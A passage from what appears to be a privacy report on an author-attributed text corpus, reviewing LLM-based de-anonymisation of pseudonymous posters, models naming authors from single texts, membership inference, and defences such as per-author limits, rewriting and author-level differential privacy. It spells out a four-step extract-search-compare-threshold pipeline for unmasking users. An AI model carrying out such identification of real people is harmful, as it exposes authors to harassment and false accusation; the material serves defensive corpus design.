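Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* how to find a subscriber's record in the Netflix Prize dataset with a little outside knowledge, such as a few ratings the person had posted publicly on IMDb. Their program scores every record by how well its films, ratings and dates agree with what the attacker knows, and returns no match if no record fits well enough.

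An unusual shared detail is better evidence than a common one. When Lermen and colleagues adapted the attack to details such as cities and employers, they scored two profiles like this:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{f \in A \cap B} w_f}{\sum_{f \in A \cup B} w_f}, \qquad w_f = \frac{1}{\log(1 + c_f)}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of details in the two profiles, and $c_f$ is the number of people who have detail $f$. If every weight $w_f$ were 1, this would be the Jaccard similarity from the section on deduplication. With natural logarithms, a detail shared by 20 people has a weight of 0.33, and one shared by 5,000 has a weight of 0.12.

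The security specialist Schneier (2007) reports in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* that eight ratings are enough to single out 99 percent of Netflix records, even if two of the ratings are wrong and the dates are up to two weeks off. Looking back on the attack in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the idea behind quasi-identifiers back at least 60 years. They add that making a few details vaguer gives little protection when a record contains hundreds of them.

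Singling out a record does not necessarily reveal its owner's name, though. According to an editor's note on the data-science site KDnuggets (2007), the researchers tried the method on a few dozen IMDb users and found a strong match for two. There may have been so few matches partly because the dataset covered only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, so many of the IMDb users probably had no record in it.

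The attack could work on part of LHLC with hardly any changes. LHLC's Amazon reviewers average 74 reviews each, far more than eight, and some people review the same products elsewhere under their own names. The attack is much less useful for ordinary posts, because someone first has to extract a list of films, towns or employers from the text.

### Matching profiles in four steps

Language models can do that conversion. The method of Lermen and colleagues has four steps:

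1. **Extract.** A model reads each person's posts and writes a short profile of the facts in them. For u4817, it might list a job on a dialysis ward, the town of Tarnwick, an age of about forty, running and a boat.
2. **Search.** A program turns each profile into an embedding and finds the closest profiles in the candidate pool. Unlike the style embeddings in the previous section, these represent what the profiles are about.
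3. **Compare.** A model compares the target's profile with those on the shortlist, and picks the most likely match or none.
4. **Set a threshold.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only those above a threshold, chosen so that, say, 99 percent of accepted matches are right.

The first step is the attribute inference described in the section on personal details, and the other three use the inferred attributes to identify the author. Nobody has to decide beforehand which details matter, and a detail such as a boat can be decisive for one author but irrelevant for another.

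Each step also looks like ordinary work, since people routinely use language models to summarise, search and rank. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that the companies running the models can reliably detect and block such attacks.

### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

The most realistic of Lermen and colleagues' large tests started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners' accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum where many people use pseudonyms. The researchers found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, so they knew the correct matches. They then had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News biographies, but leave in towns, universities, interests and technical skills. The candidates were about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

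The table shows each method's recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize attack, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the full method matched about 445 people correctly and four or five incorrectly. The older method matched one person. It ranked the right account first for 5.1 percent of people, but its scores couldn't distinguish those matches from its many wrong ones.

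Searching by embedding has a milder form of the same weakness. Its recall falls from 26 to 4 percent as the required precision rises, while the full method's recall falls only from 54 to 45 percent. The comparison step therefore finds additional matches and gives the attacker a good idea of which matches to trust.

The 45.1 percent recall is only approximate, because the paper's analysis of pool sizes reports 33.0 percent for the same pool and precision without explaining the difference. At 99 percent precision, a few wrong guesses determine the threshold, so recall probably varies somewhat between runs. Both figures are hundreds of times the older method's recall.

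The Hacker News result is worrying for corpus builders because the researchers prepared the profiles roughly as many builders do, by removing direct identifiers and keeping everything else. In this test, someone with a list of professional profiles could still identify a third to almost half of the people.

Lermen and colleagues also gave a model web access but no candidate list. They took 25 Reddit users who posted about academic subjects and whose account names revealed who they were, then removed the direct identifiers. The model named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly, and gave no answer for 7. Of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. These samples are small, but the results contrast sharply with those for the news articles in the previous section, where a web search based largely on style hardly ever put the right journalist on the shortlist.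 A search engine can find people who work on a given subject at a given university, but it can't find people by writing habits such as preferring "since" to "because".

### Shared films and a one-year gap

Few people publicly link their accounts, so for larger tests Lermen and colleagues split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves.

In one test, the two halves came from different communities. The test covered 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 in both Reddit's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror films. A model reduced the posts to reviews of particular films, each with a date and an estimated rating. Everyone in the test had mentioned at least one film in both halves. The table shows recall by the number of films the two halves shared.

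| Films in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Most people were safe in this test, because almost half of them had only one film in common between the two halves. But in the most talkative group, opinions about ten films were enough to identify nearly half the people at 90 percent precision, without a job, town or age. A detector of personal details would not remove film titles. To reduce this risk, a builder has to limit how many such details one code connects, for example by keeping fewer posts per author.

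In the other test, Lermen and colleagues split each person's comments into earlier and later halves separated by a one-year gap. They chose people with at least 100 comments on each side and discarded everything written during the gap, so that the halves wouldn't discuss the same news or house move. They searched for 5,000 people in a pool of 10,000 later histories. For this test, the older method compared the lists of subreddits in which people had posted.

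| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize attack, adapted | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| With comparison | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| With comparison and ranking of matches | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The last row uses a different way of setting the threshold, in which a model compares the proposed matches with each other and ranks them from most to least plausible. Ranking needs many targets at once, so it doesn't help someone pursuing a single person, but anyone who downloads a user-attributed corpus has thousands. In the film test, however, ranking did worse than asking the model for a confidence score, perhaps because a weaker model did the ranking.

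The result also limits how well a builder can protect authors by giving them a new code every year. Many people keep the same profession, hobbies and political views even when they change jobs or move house, and those traits were enough to reconnect over a third of the histories at 99 percent precision.

### Precision when many authors have no match

In all the tests above, every target had a match in the pool. When most authors have no match, false matches can outnumber correct ones, as in the blog example at the end of the previous section.

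Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let $\pi$ be the share of authors who have a match in the pool. The hit rate $h$ is the share of those authors whom the attacker matches correctly, and the wrong-match rate $m$ is the share whom the attacker matches with someone else. For authors who have no match, the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share for whom the attacker proposes one anyway. Then

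$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the hit rate is 30 percent, the wrong-match rate 1 percent and the false-alarm rate 0.1 percent. For a corpus of 100,000 histories, the formula gives these results:

| Authors with a match | Correct matches | Wrong matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one in two) | 15,000 | 500 | 50 | 96% |
| 1,000 (one in a hundred) | 300 | 10 | 99 | 73% |
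| 10 (one in ten thousand) | 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 3% |

The attack is equally good in every row, but the number of people who have no match changes, and any answer for them is wrong. A published precision therefore applies only to pools in which a similar share of authors have a match. The 99 percent precision in the LinkedIn test would be lower for an attacker who didn't know whether the targets used Hacker News.

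Attackers can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one author in 10,000 had a match, their method, without the final ranking, would still find about 9 percent of matchable authors at 90 percent precision. Their test was too small to support this estimate. With so few matchable authors, 90 percent precision allows only about one false alarm per million unmatched histories, and the test included only 5,000. The estimate must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 caused a false alarm. By the $3/m$ rule from the section on personal details, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.06 percent, which would put precision below 2 percent.

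As in the blog example, an attacker can still check the proposed matches one by one. False matches also do harm, since someone may harass or fire a person over posts that a stranger wrote.

### Naming the author of a single text

An attacker may not need a pool of candidate authors if a language model has already learned how a person writes and what they write about. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author. The models had no web access, candidate list or samples of anyone's writing, so any prior information about the author had to come from their training.

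The Reddit part of the study used 1,258 comments from 32 communities, all posted after 22 September 2026. Each contained at least 200 words of the author's own text. Desai and colleagues removed quoted lines and left out comments that contained the author's account name, links to personal pages or sensitive disclosures. An answer counted only if it was the exact account name.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right account for 31 percent of the comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17 percent, and the other models for 5 to 12 percent. Fable 5.2 named 26 percent of 860 users at least once. This share is slightly lower than the share of comments because active users contributed more comments and were easier to name.

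Another part of the study showed that a list of candidates makes the task easier. Desai and colleagues had access to 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55 percent of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 percent. The highest possible score was 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

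Refusals offered little protection. Fable 5.2 answered for all but 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. When the researchers used the same model through a different product, it gave no answer for 323, so developers can make refusals more common.

### Activity and familiarity

The average is 31 percent, but the figure varies greatly from person to person. The table groups the comments by how much their authors had written in the same subreddit over a year.

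| Author's posts and comments in the subreddit | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The likely explanation is that the models were trained on more text by active users. The companies don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues couldn't check this directly. Instead, they gave the models only an account name and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3.

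The familiarity ratings predicted success better than activity did. In random pairs of one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89 percent of the time and the higher activity 78 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). The researchers also ran Fable 5.2 five times on each comment. It was right all five times for 93 percent of the 96 comments by the 39 users it rated most familiar, but for only one of the 281 comments by users it rated 0.

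Between these extremes, the result depends on how long the model reasons. For accounts that Fable 5.2 had only a little information about, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at the highest. Only 19 accounts were in that group, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, someone willing to pay for more computation may be able to identify a person whom today's models usually fail to name.

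Results also varied widely between communities. Fable 5.2 named the writer for 79 percent of comments in a C++ forum, 50 percent in a general programming forum, and only 13 percent in a forum for anthropology questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums to make their models better at coding. A small group of regulars with recognisable specialities could also make a forum's commenters easier to name.

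Longer texts were easier to attribute, most clearly in stories and peer reviews. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000. The study has no results for Reddit comments as short as a typical LHLC post. LHLC's Reddit posts average about 120 tokens (some 90 words), less than half the study's minimum length, and its tweets are far shorter. A single LHLC post would therefore probably be harder to attribute than the Reddit comments in the study. But an attacker with the corpus could give a model an author's whole history, which Desai and colleagues didn't try.

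The stronger models' stated confidence also helped indicate which answers were correct. Across all the recent public texts (Reddit comments, stories, scientific papers and peer reviews), Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25 percent for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were correct. An attacker who ignored the rest would keep about four-fifths of the correct answers. Only 0.3 percent of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent. The confidence of the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much less reliable, averaging 43 percent although only 5 percent of its answers were correct.

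What a model knows about an author can also help it imitate that person. Given only the account name and the subreddit, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then tried to name the author of each imitation. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45 percent of the 166 accounts that it had rated familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor had identified. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the test doesn't show that they would fool a human reader.

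A model can give an exact account name only if it has learned to connect that name with the person's writing, most likely from pages that displayed both. Replacing account names with codes stops a new model from learning the connection from the corpus. Neither this nor deleting the posts helps against models already trained on the original site.

### Whether the models use style or content

Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on the content of people's posts. Their models reduced each posting history to facts or film reviews before looking for a match, which discards most of what stylometry measures. Correcting every author's spelling would therefore probably change their results little.

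The models in the later study received the original text, so they could use both subject matter and writing habits, and their explanations mentioned both. For the conference reviews, references to earlier research and signs of technical understanding appeared more often in explanations of correct answers, while remarks on the general form of a review were more common in explanations of wrong ones. This suggests that content mattered a lot, although a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

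Desai and colleagues tested whether the topic alone would have been enough to identify the author. They gave Opus 5.5 only part of the information about 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. For 789 journal reviews, they gave it the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who had reviewed it.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Correct |
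|---|---|
| Five keywords about a paper | 12% |
| The paper's title and abstract | 53% |
| The paper's full text | 76% |
| Title and abstract of a reviewed paper | 2% |
| The full review | 28% |

The broad topic doesn't explain all the identifications, but a full text contains the author's arguments, examples and favourite references as well as their style. Fable 5.2 identified 80 percent of the reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17 percent of the others.

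There was no such test for Reddit, so nobody can tell how much of the 31 percent comes from style. A fairer test would use comments by several regulars on the same question, or comments by one person in unrelated communities. Neither study measured how well a model recognises an author from style alone. The controlled tests of style embeddings in the previous section are still better evidence of that, and the rewriting tests in the next section add some more.

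### Objections and replies

People who link their accounts may be unusually easy to identify. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile isn't trying to hide, and probably talks about work more openly than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have made their figures too high, even though they removed the links and names. They point out that researchers can check answers only for people whose identities are known, but this leaves the success rate for careful users unknown. The 45 percent is best read as a figure for people who write openly under a pseudonym, as many authors in a public corpus do.

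Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than two separate accounts would, because the person uses one platform under one name and has no reason to behave differently in each half. The one-year gap removes similarities caused by shared news and passing circumstances, but not these. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method worked in several different settings, including one with separate platforms. However, recall in those settings ranged from 8.5 to 67 percent at 90 percent precision, so the method worked in each setting but its success rate varied widely.

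The figures for very large pools are extrapolations. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{recall} = 98.35 - 8.88 \log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and recall is in percent. Each tenfold increase in the pool thus costs about nine percentage points, which gives 45 percent for a million candidates and 27 percent for 100 million. For the Reddit histories, a similar line through only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000, gives 35 percent for a million. The researchers call that extrapolation coarse. A million candidates is a plausible number for a large platform and two steps beyond the Reddit data, so 35 percent is a reasonable guess. The estimate for 100 million is much weaker, because no one knows whether the line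 stays straight.

Finally, the models may have memorised the sites. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Reddit and Hacker News, but not LinkedIn. They argue that memory can't explain everything, because their results improved when the models reasoned for longer. The later study weakens this argument, since longer reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 name users it had learned only a little about in training, which looks like better recall. Lermen and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that an attacker benefits from a model's memory just as much as from its reasoning. LHLC's authors come from the same kinds of public site, so the models may have memorised them too.

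Desai and colleagues were testing what models had learned about authors, so the objection would hold only if the models had already been trained on the test texts with their authors' names. They therefore used Reddit comments posted after Opus 5.5 was released, which rules this out for its 17 percent result. Fable 5.2 was released after they collected the comments, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so its main training should not have included them. The conference reviews are the best evidence, because neither their text nor their authorship had been public. Fable 5.2 could name more than half of the reviewers only because it had learned about them from other writing. A model could identify volunteers who donate private messages to a corpus in the same way, if they also write a lot in public.

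## Reducing the remaining risk in the corpus and in the trained model

Even after the builder removes the names, an author's history still contains their topics, personal facts and writing habits, which is enough for the attacks in the last two sections. The builder can weaken these attacks by keeping less of each history or by changing the posts. The trained model needs separate protection, because it can reveal information about authors even if the corpus never leaves the builder's server.

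### Fewer posts per author

Limiting the text kept from each author weakens every attack on the corpus, because they all work better with more text. Suppose u4817 mentions twelve films, each in one post, that another account also mentions. If the builder keeps a random quarter of u4817's posts, about three of those films remain. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, recall at 90 percent precision was 48 percent for people with ten or more films in common and 8 percent for people with two to four. Stylometry also becomes harder. At half a bit of evidence per post, the figure assumed earlier, cutting an author from 200 posts to 30 reduces the evidence from 100 bits to 15, slightly less than it takes to single out one person among 100,000.

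HaRT gained much less from history beyond about 4,000 tokens, so limiting each author's text to that length should lose little of the benefit if larger models behave the same way. The limit would leave the average Twitter author's text in LHLC intact and remove over a third of the average Reddit author's. The builder should keep consecutive posts so that the model can still learn how one leads to the next. An older run of posts is slightly safer than a recent one, because people's styles drift within a couple of years and an attacker's samples are probably recent.

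Some posts concern several people, such as a reply that quotes two others. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes an algorithm that counts such a post towards the contribution limit of everyone involved, then keeps as many posts as it can without anyone exceeding the limit. In a corpus without quotations, where each post belongs to one author, the builder can simply count each author's posts.

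### Codes that change over time, and coarser dates

Changing an author's code periodically limits how much a match reveals, because it stops an attacker from combining facts from different periods, but it doesn't necessarily make the author harder to find. Suppose an attacker can identify 30 percent of complete histories but only 10 percent of quarter-length ones. With a single code, an author has a 30 percent chance of having their whole history exposed. With four codes, the attacker has a 34 percent chance of identifying at least one piece, assuming the chances are independent, but on average only 10 percent of the text is exposed.

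An attacker may also rejoin the pieces, as Lermen and colleagues did with over a third of the Reddit histories they split. Those pieces had at least 100 comments each, and shorter pieces should be harder to rejoin.

Splitting an author's history gives the model less context. In an 8,000-token history, a post has on average 4,000 tokens of text before it, but only 2,000 if the history is split in half.

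Coarser dates make posts harder to match with an archive, but they protect a single post better than an author's posting history. Reddit has averaged about 1.1 million comments a day, so a single comment is hard to identify from its date alone. But if an author has 50 dated posts, hardly anyone else will have posted on the same 50 days. Even if each of the 49 gaps between those posts is labelled only as short, medium or long, there are $3^{49}$ possible patterns, more than enough to distinguish every account on the site.

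The safest choice is therefore to remove the dates and keep only the order of the posts. The model then can't distinguish a reply written two minutes later from one written after two years of silence, which matters if it is meant to track moods. Removing dates also doesn't protect posts whose content reveals when they were written. Anyone who looks up when Tarnwick lost power can date u4817's April post to the day.

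### Removing rare topics

Rare topics are the most useful for matching profiles. A corpus builder can use a language model to list each author's topics, then count how many authors share each topic and replace or delete mentions of any topic shared by fewer than, say, 20. A post about restoring a particular kind of church organ might have to be deleted entirely.

Like the labels in the blog corpus, common topics can still identify people in combination. If five topics each appear in 5 percent of 100,000 histories, independently of one another, the expected number of authors with all five is

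$$100{,}000 \times 0.05^5 \approx 0.03$$

An author who writes about all five topics is therefore probably the only one who does. The builder would have to limit the number of topics per author as well as remove rare topics. Keeping a shorter history for each author limits the number automatically.

Removing rare topics makes a corpus less useful for human language modelling. A model can predict the word "football" without information about the author, but it needs the author's history to expect a word about church organs. The corpus would also represent people with unusual jobs, illnesses or interests less well. No published experiment appears to have measured either effect in author histories, or the effect of changing codes. Removing rare topics and changing codes are therefore reasonable precautions of unknown strength.

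### Rewriting posts to blur style

Rewriting posts is meant to defeat stylometry, and it also makes them harder to find by searching for their wording. Several groups have tested it.

Zhang and Zhang used their attack system, SALA, to guide the rewriting. SALA compares an article with a journalist's other work and lists the features that identified the writer, such as sentence length or favourite technical terms. A language model then rewrites the article with instructions to change those features. Zhang and Zhang compared this method with a plain request to paraphrase.

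Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. They made two versions of each text, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors, and averaged the results. The table shows results from both studies. Scores are F1 for the targeted news test and the share of texts whose author the attacker found for all the others.

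| Texts | Attacker | Original | Plain paraphrase | Rewritten to hide style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, one suspect | SALA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| News, database of journalists (top three) | SALA | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | – | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | – | 6.9% |
| Unpublished peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | – | about 15% |
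| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | – | about 15% |
| Short stories | Argon | 18.6% | – | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | – | 31.4% |

SALA's guided rewriting looks very effective against SALA's own attribution. In the test with one suspect, half the articles were by that person, so calling every article a match would score 0.67, and SALA scored lower than that on the rewritten texts. But the rewriting targeted the features that SALA measures, and Zhang and Zhang did not test a different attacker, such as a style embedding, or one that adapts to the rewriting. An attacker who knows how a builder rewrote a corpus can rewrite the candidates' known texts in the same way before comparing them.

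Desai and colleagues' results are a better guide for builders because the attacking models were not limited to a fixed list of style measures. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 still succeeded about 62 percent as often on rewritten texts as on the originals. Rewriting gave even less protection to authors the model knew well. For 34 stories by very familiar authors, it named the writers of 32 from the originals and an average of 27.5 from the rewritten versions. The group didn't report how the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 did on rewritten texts.

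### What remains after the style has changed

The differences between kinds of text suggest that content explains much of the identification that remains possible after rewriting. Rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success on research papers by only about a tenth. In a separate test on papers, it named a co-author from the title and abstract alone in 53 percent of cases. For unpublished peer reviews, which discuss someone else's paper, rewriting reduced identifications by over 60 percent. The comparison is rough, since the reviews came from only six people and some of the original style may have survived.

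Lermen and colleagues' success is clearer evidence, because their method discards most of the writing style before it compares people. Rewriting u4817's posts in flawless formal English would not make the dialysis ward, the town and the half marathon any less useful to that method.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much personal variation disappears when a language model polishes someone's writing. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared how widely the texts varied in writing complexity. Where the reduction was statistically significant, the variance fell by 21 to 50 percent. Because variance is a squared measure, the typical distance from the average fell by only 11 to 29 percent, so many differences between writers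 remained.

In a second experiment on other texts, the group trained classifiers to recognise author traits in the originals, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The average F1 score fell by about six points but stayed above chance. For gender it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, with chance at 0.50. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, with chance at 0.24, so very little of that signal was left. These figures may overstate the protection, because the classifiers were not trained on rewritten text, and an attacker could easily train them on it. However, the rewriting models were old, and a newer model instructed to hide style might remove more.

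Rewriting made the classifiers err in a consistent direction, more often judging authors to be older, male, politically liberal and less empathetic. A model trained on the rewritten posts would therefore learn from histories that are blander than the originals and skewed towards these traits.

### What rewriting costs a personalised model

*Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) measured this loss directly. The study used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite the tweet histories of 250 people, removing demographic and personal details, making cultural and specialist references vaguer, and turning slang into formal prose. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the results and sent back any history that still contained such material. Two further models judged that the meaning had survived in 94.8 percent of histories on average.

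Claude Sonnet 4 then reworded one tweet for each person, guided by either the person's original history or the cleaned one. The judges compared its version with the person's own and chose the one that better fitted the original history. When the model had worked from the original history, they preferred its version 49.7 percent of the time, which is about as good as it could be. When it had worked from the cleaned history, that fell to 13.0 percent.

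The two judges gave very different values for the second figure (22.4 percent and 3.6 percent), but both found a large loss. Part of that loss must come from the references and personal details that the cleaning removed along with the style. The experiment also gave the model a history while it was writing, and training on 100,000 cleaned histories might have a different effect. Still, a model seems unlikely to learn someone's slang from posts that no longer contain any.

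The privacy gain is less clear, because Arefin and Hammad counted risky features in the cleaned histories but didn't try to identify anyone from them. The share of histories with informal language, which a personalised model needs, fell from 98.8 percent to zero, and the share with specialist references fell from 66.0 to 3.2 percent. The share with personal details fell only from 81.6 to 48.4 percent.

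If a corpus is meant to teach a model how individuals write, shortening each author's history works better than rewriting every post. The remaining posts keep the author's own words, and the cut removes facts about the author as well as samples of their style. Rewriting makes more sense for a few posts, such as those containing a phrase that recurs throughout one author's history and appears in no one else's. It also suits a corpus meant to teach a model about people's opinions or circumstances but not how they write.

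### What a trained model can reveal

If a builder trains a model on author histories and publishes only the model, an attacker can still try to make it reproduce a memorised post. Deduplication reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Training on author histories may add a risk that the usual memorisation test misses. HU-Llama's training text joins a person's posts in order, so someone could prompt the model with that person's early posts. If the model had memorised the sequence, it might produce later posts, including ones the person has since deleted. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would be easy to do by prompting with whole earlier posts instead of the usual 50 tokens from the same post.

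An attacker can also test whether a text was in the training data, which is called membership inference. These tests have improved quickly for fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a method that examines where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong next token. If the text was in the training data, the fine-tuned model tends to give the right token a higher probability at those points than the original model did. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of texts, the method detected 14.0 percent of training texts, compared with 1.8 percent for earlier work.

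It is harder for an attacker to tell whether a particular sensitive detail appeared in the training data. *EL-MIA* (2025) tested this on models with 160 and 410 million parameters after one pass over the data. The attack methods scored between 51 and 59 percent, where guessing would score 50.

### Testing whether an author was in the training data

User inference asks the same question about a person. It is more worrying for a user-attributed corpus because the attacker doesn't need any of the posts that the model was trained on. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed how it works with other posts by the same author. For $m$ such posts, $x_1$ to $x_m$, the attacker computes

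$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the trained model gives to a post, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a similar model that wasn't trained on the author, such as the original base model. If training on u4817's history taught the model to expect "irregardless", it will give a higher probability to u4817's new posts too. A high average suggests that u4817 was in the corpus.

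Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned small models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on Reddit comments, news articles and company emails. The attack sometimes succeeded almost perfectly, but it depended heavily on the data. In a simplified model of the attack, they showed that the expected score for author $u$ is at most

$$\alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

Here $\alpha_u$ is the author's share of the training data, and $\chi^2$ measures how much that author's writing, $D_u$, differs from everyone else's, $D_{-u}$. Halving an author's share halves this limit. People who write a lot, or write unusually, are therefore easiest to detect, and the experimental results were consistent with this. Adding a simple repeated feature to a person's texts, such as a signature or a characteristic phrase, improved the attack by up to 40 percent.

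This is a second reason to limit posts per author and cut repeated sign-offs. Kandpal and colleagues found that a limit can work well, but only when the corpus has enough authors to make up for the lost text. Removing duplicates within each person's texts also helped, though the attack could succeed without them.

A newer method combines the evidence from several posts more carefully. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, compare each of a person's posts with posts by people known to be outside the training data. For each post, they estimate the share $q$ of outsiders' posts that score at least as high, then average the evidence:

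$$S = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \max(q_j,\, 0.05)$$

The limit of 0.05 prevents one extremely unusual post from determining the result. Two fairly unusual posts ($q$ = 0.15 each) score 1.90, while one extremely unusual post (0.01) and one ordinary post (1) score 1.50. Without the limit, the second pair would score higher.

They tested this score on a model of 125 million parameters, with up to 16 new documents from each account, mailbox or website. It separated participants from outsiders better than the existing methods they compared it with on all four datasets, one of which consisted of Reddit comments. HU-Llama is more than 60 times as large and was trained three times on its Reddit, Twitter and blog posts, so the people who wrote those posts could well be easier to detect.

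Testing many people would also produce many false accusations. Liu and colleagues decide whether a person was in the corpus by comparing that person's score with the scores of 59 outsiders. The strictest possible threshold is one in 60, which could wrongly flag about 1,700 of 100,000 people who weren't in the corpus. An attacker with more outsiders for comparison could set a stricter threshold but would detect fewer people.

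For a general corpus of public posts, learning that someone was included does little harm. The harm can be serious when a model is trained on posts from a specialised group, and Kandpal and colleagues give the example of people with a rare disease. The same test for inclusion can also help authors find out whether someone has used their posts without permission.

### Author-level differential privacy

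All the measures so far reduce risk by an amount that is hard to state. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal. At author level, the definition compares two corpora, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one lacks a single author's whole history. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

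$$Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The result of training must therefore be almost as likely without u4817 as with them. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) makes the two cases harder to tell apart. $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual advice to keep $\delta$ well below 1 divided by the number of people. For LHLC's training subset, that means well below one in 100,000.

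One way to interpret epsilon is to imagine an attacker who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that u4817 was in the corpus. Ignoring delta, this is the most that the model could raise that suspicion to:

| Epsilon | Suspicion after studying the model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The limit holds whatever the attacker does with the model or knows from other sources. Further processing of the model can't weaken the limit unless that processing uses the corpus again. A second training run on the same authors' posts adds to the privacy loss.

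The standard training method is DP-SGD. For author-level protection, each step works like this:

1. Select a random batch of authors.
2. For each author $a$, compute the gradient $g_a$, which is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that the author's posts call for.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length $C$, shrink it to $C$, so that nobody can move the model further than that.
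4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and update the model.

With an expected batch of $B$ authors, a learning rate $\eta$ and a noise multiplier $\sigma$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{a} g_a \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_a\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Habits that thousands of authors share add up across the batch and are still learned despite the noise. A habit that only u4817 has can contribute at most $C$ per step, and the noise is on the same scale. This protects privacy but limits personalised training, because the model learns how people's later posts generally follow from their earlier ones and very little about any particular person. That may be enough, because a user can supply their own history when they use the model, and most of the measured benefit for LHLC came from having the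 history available then.

### Protecting posts or protecting authors

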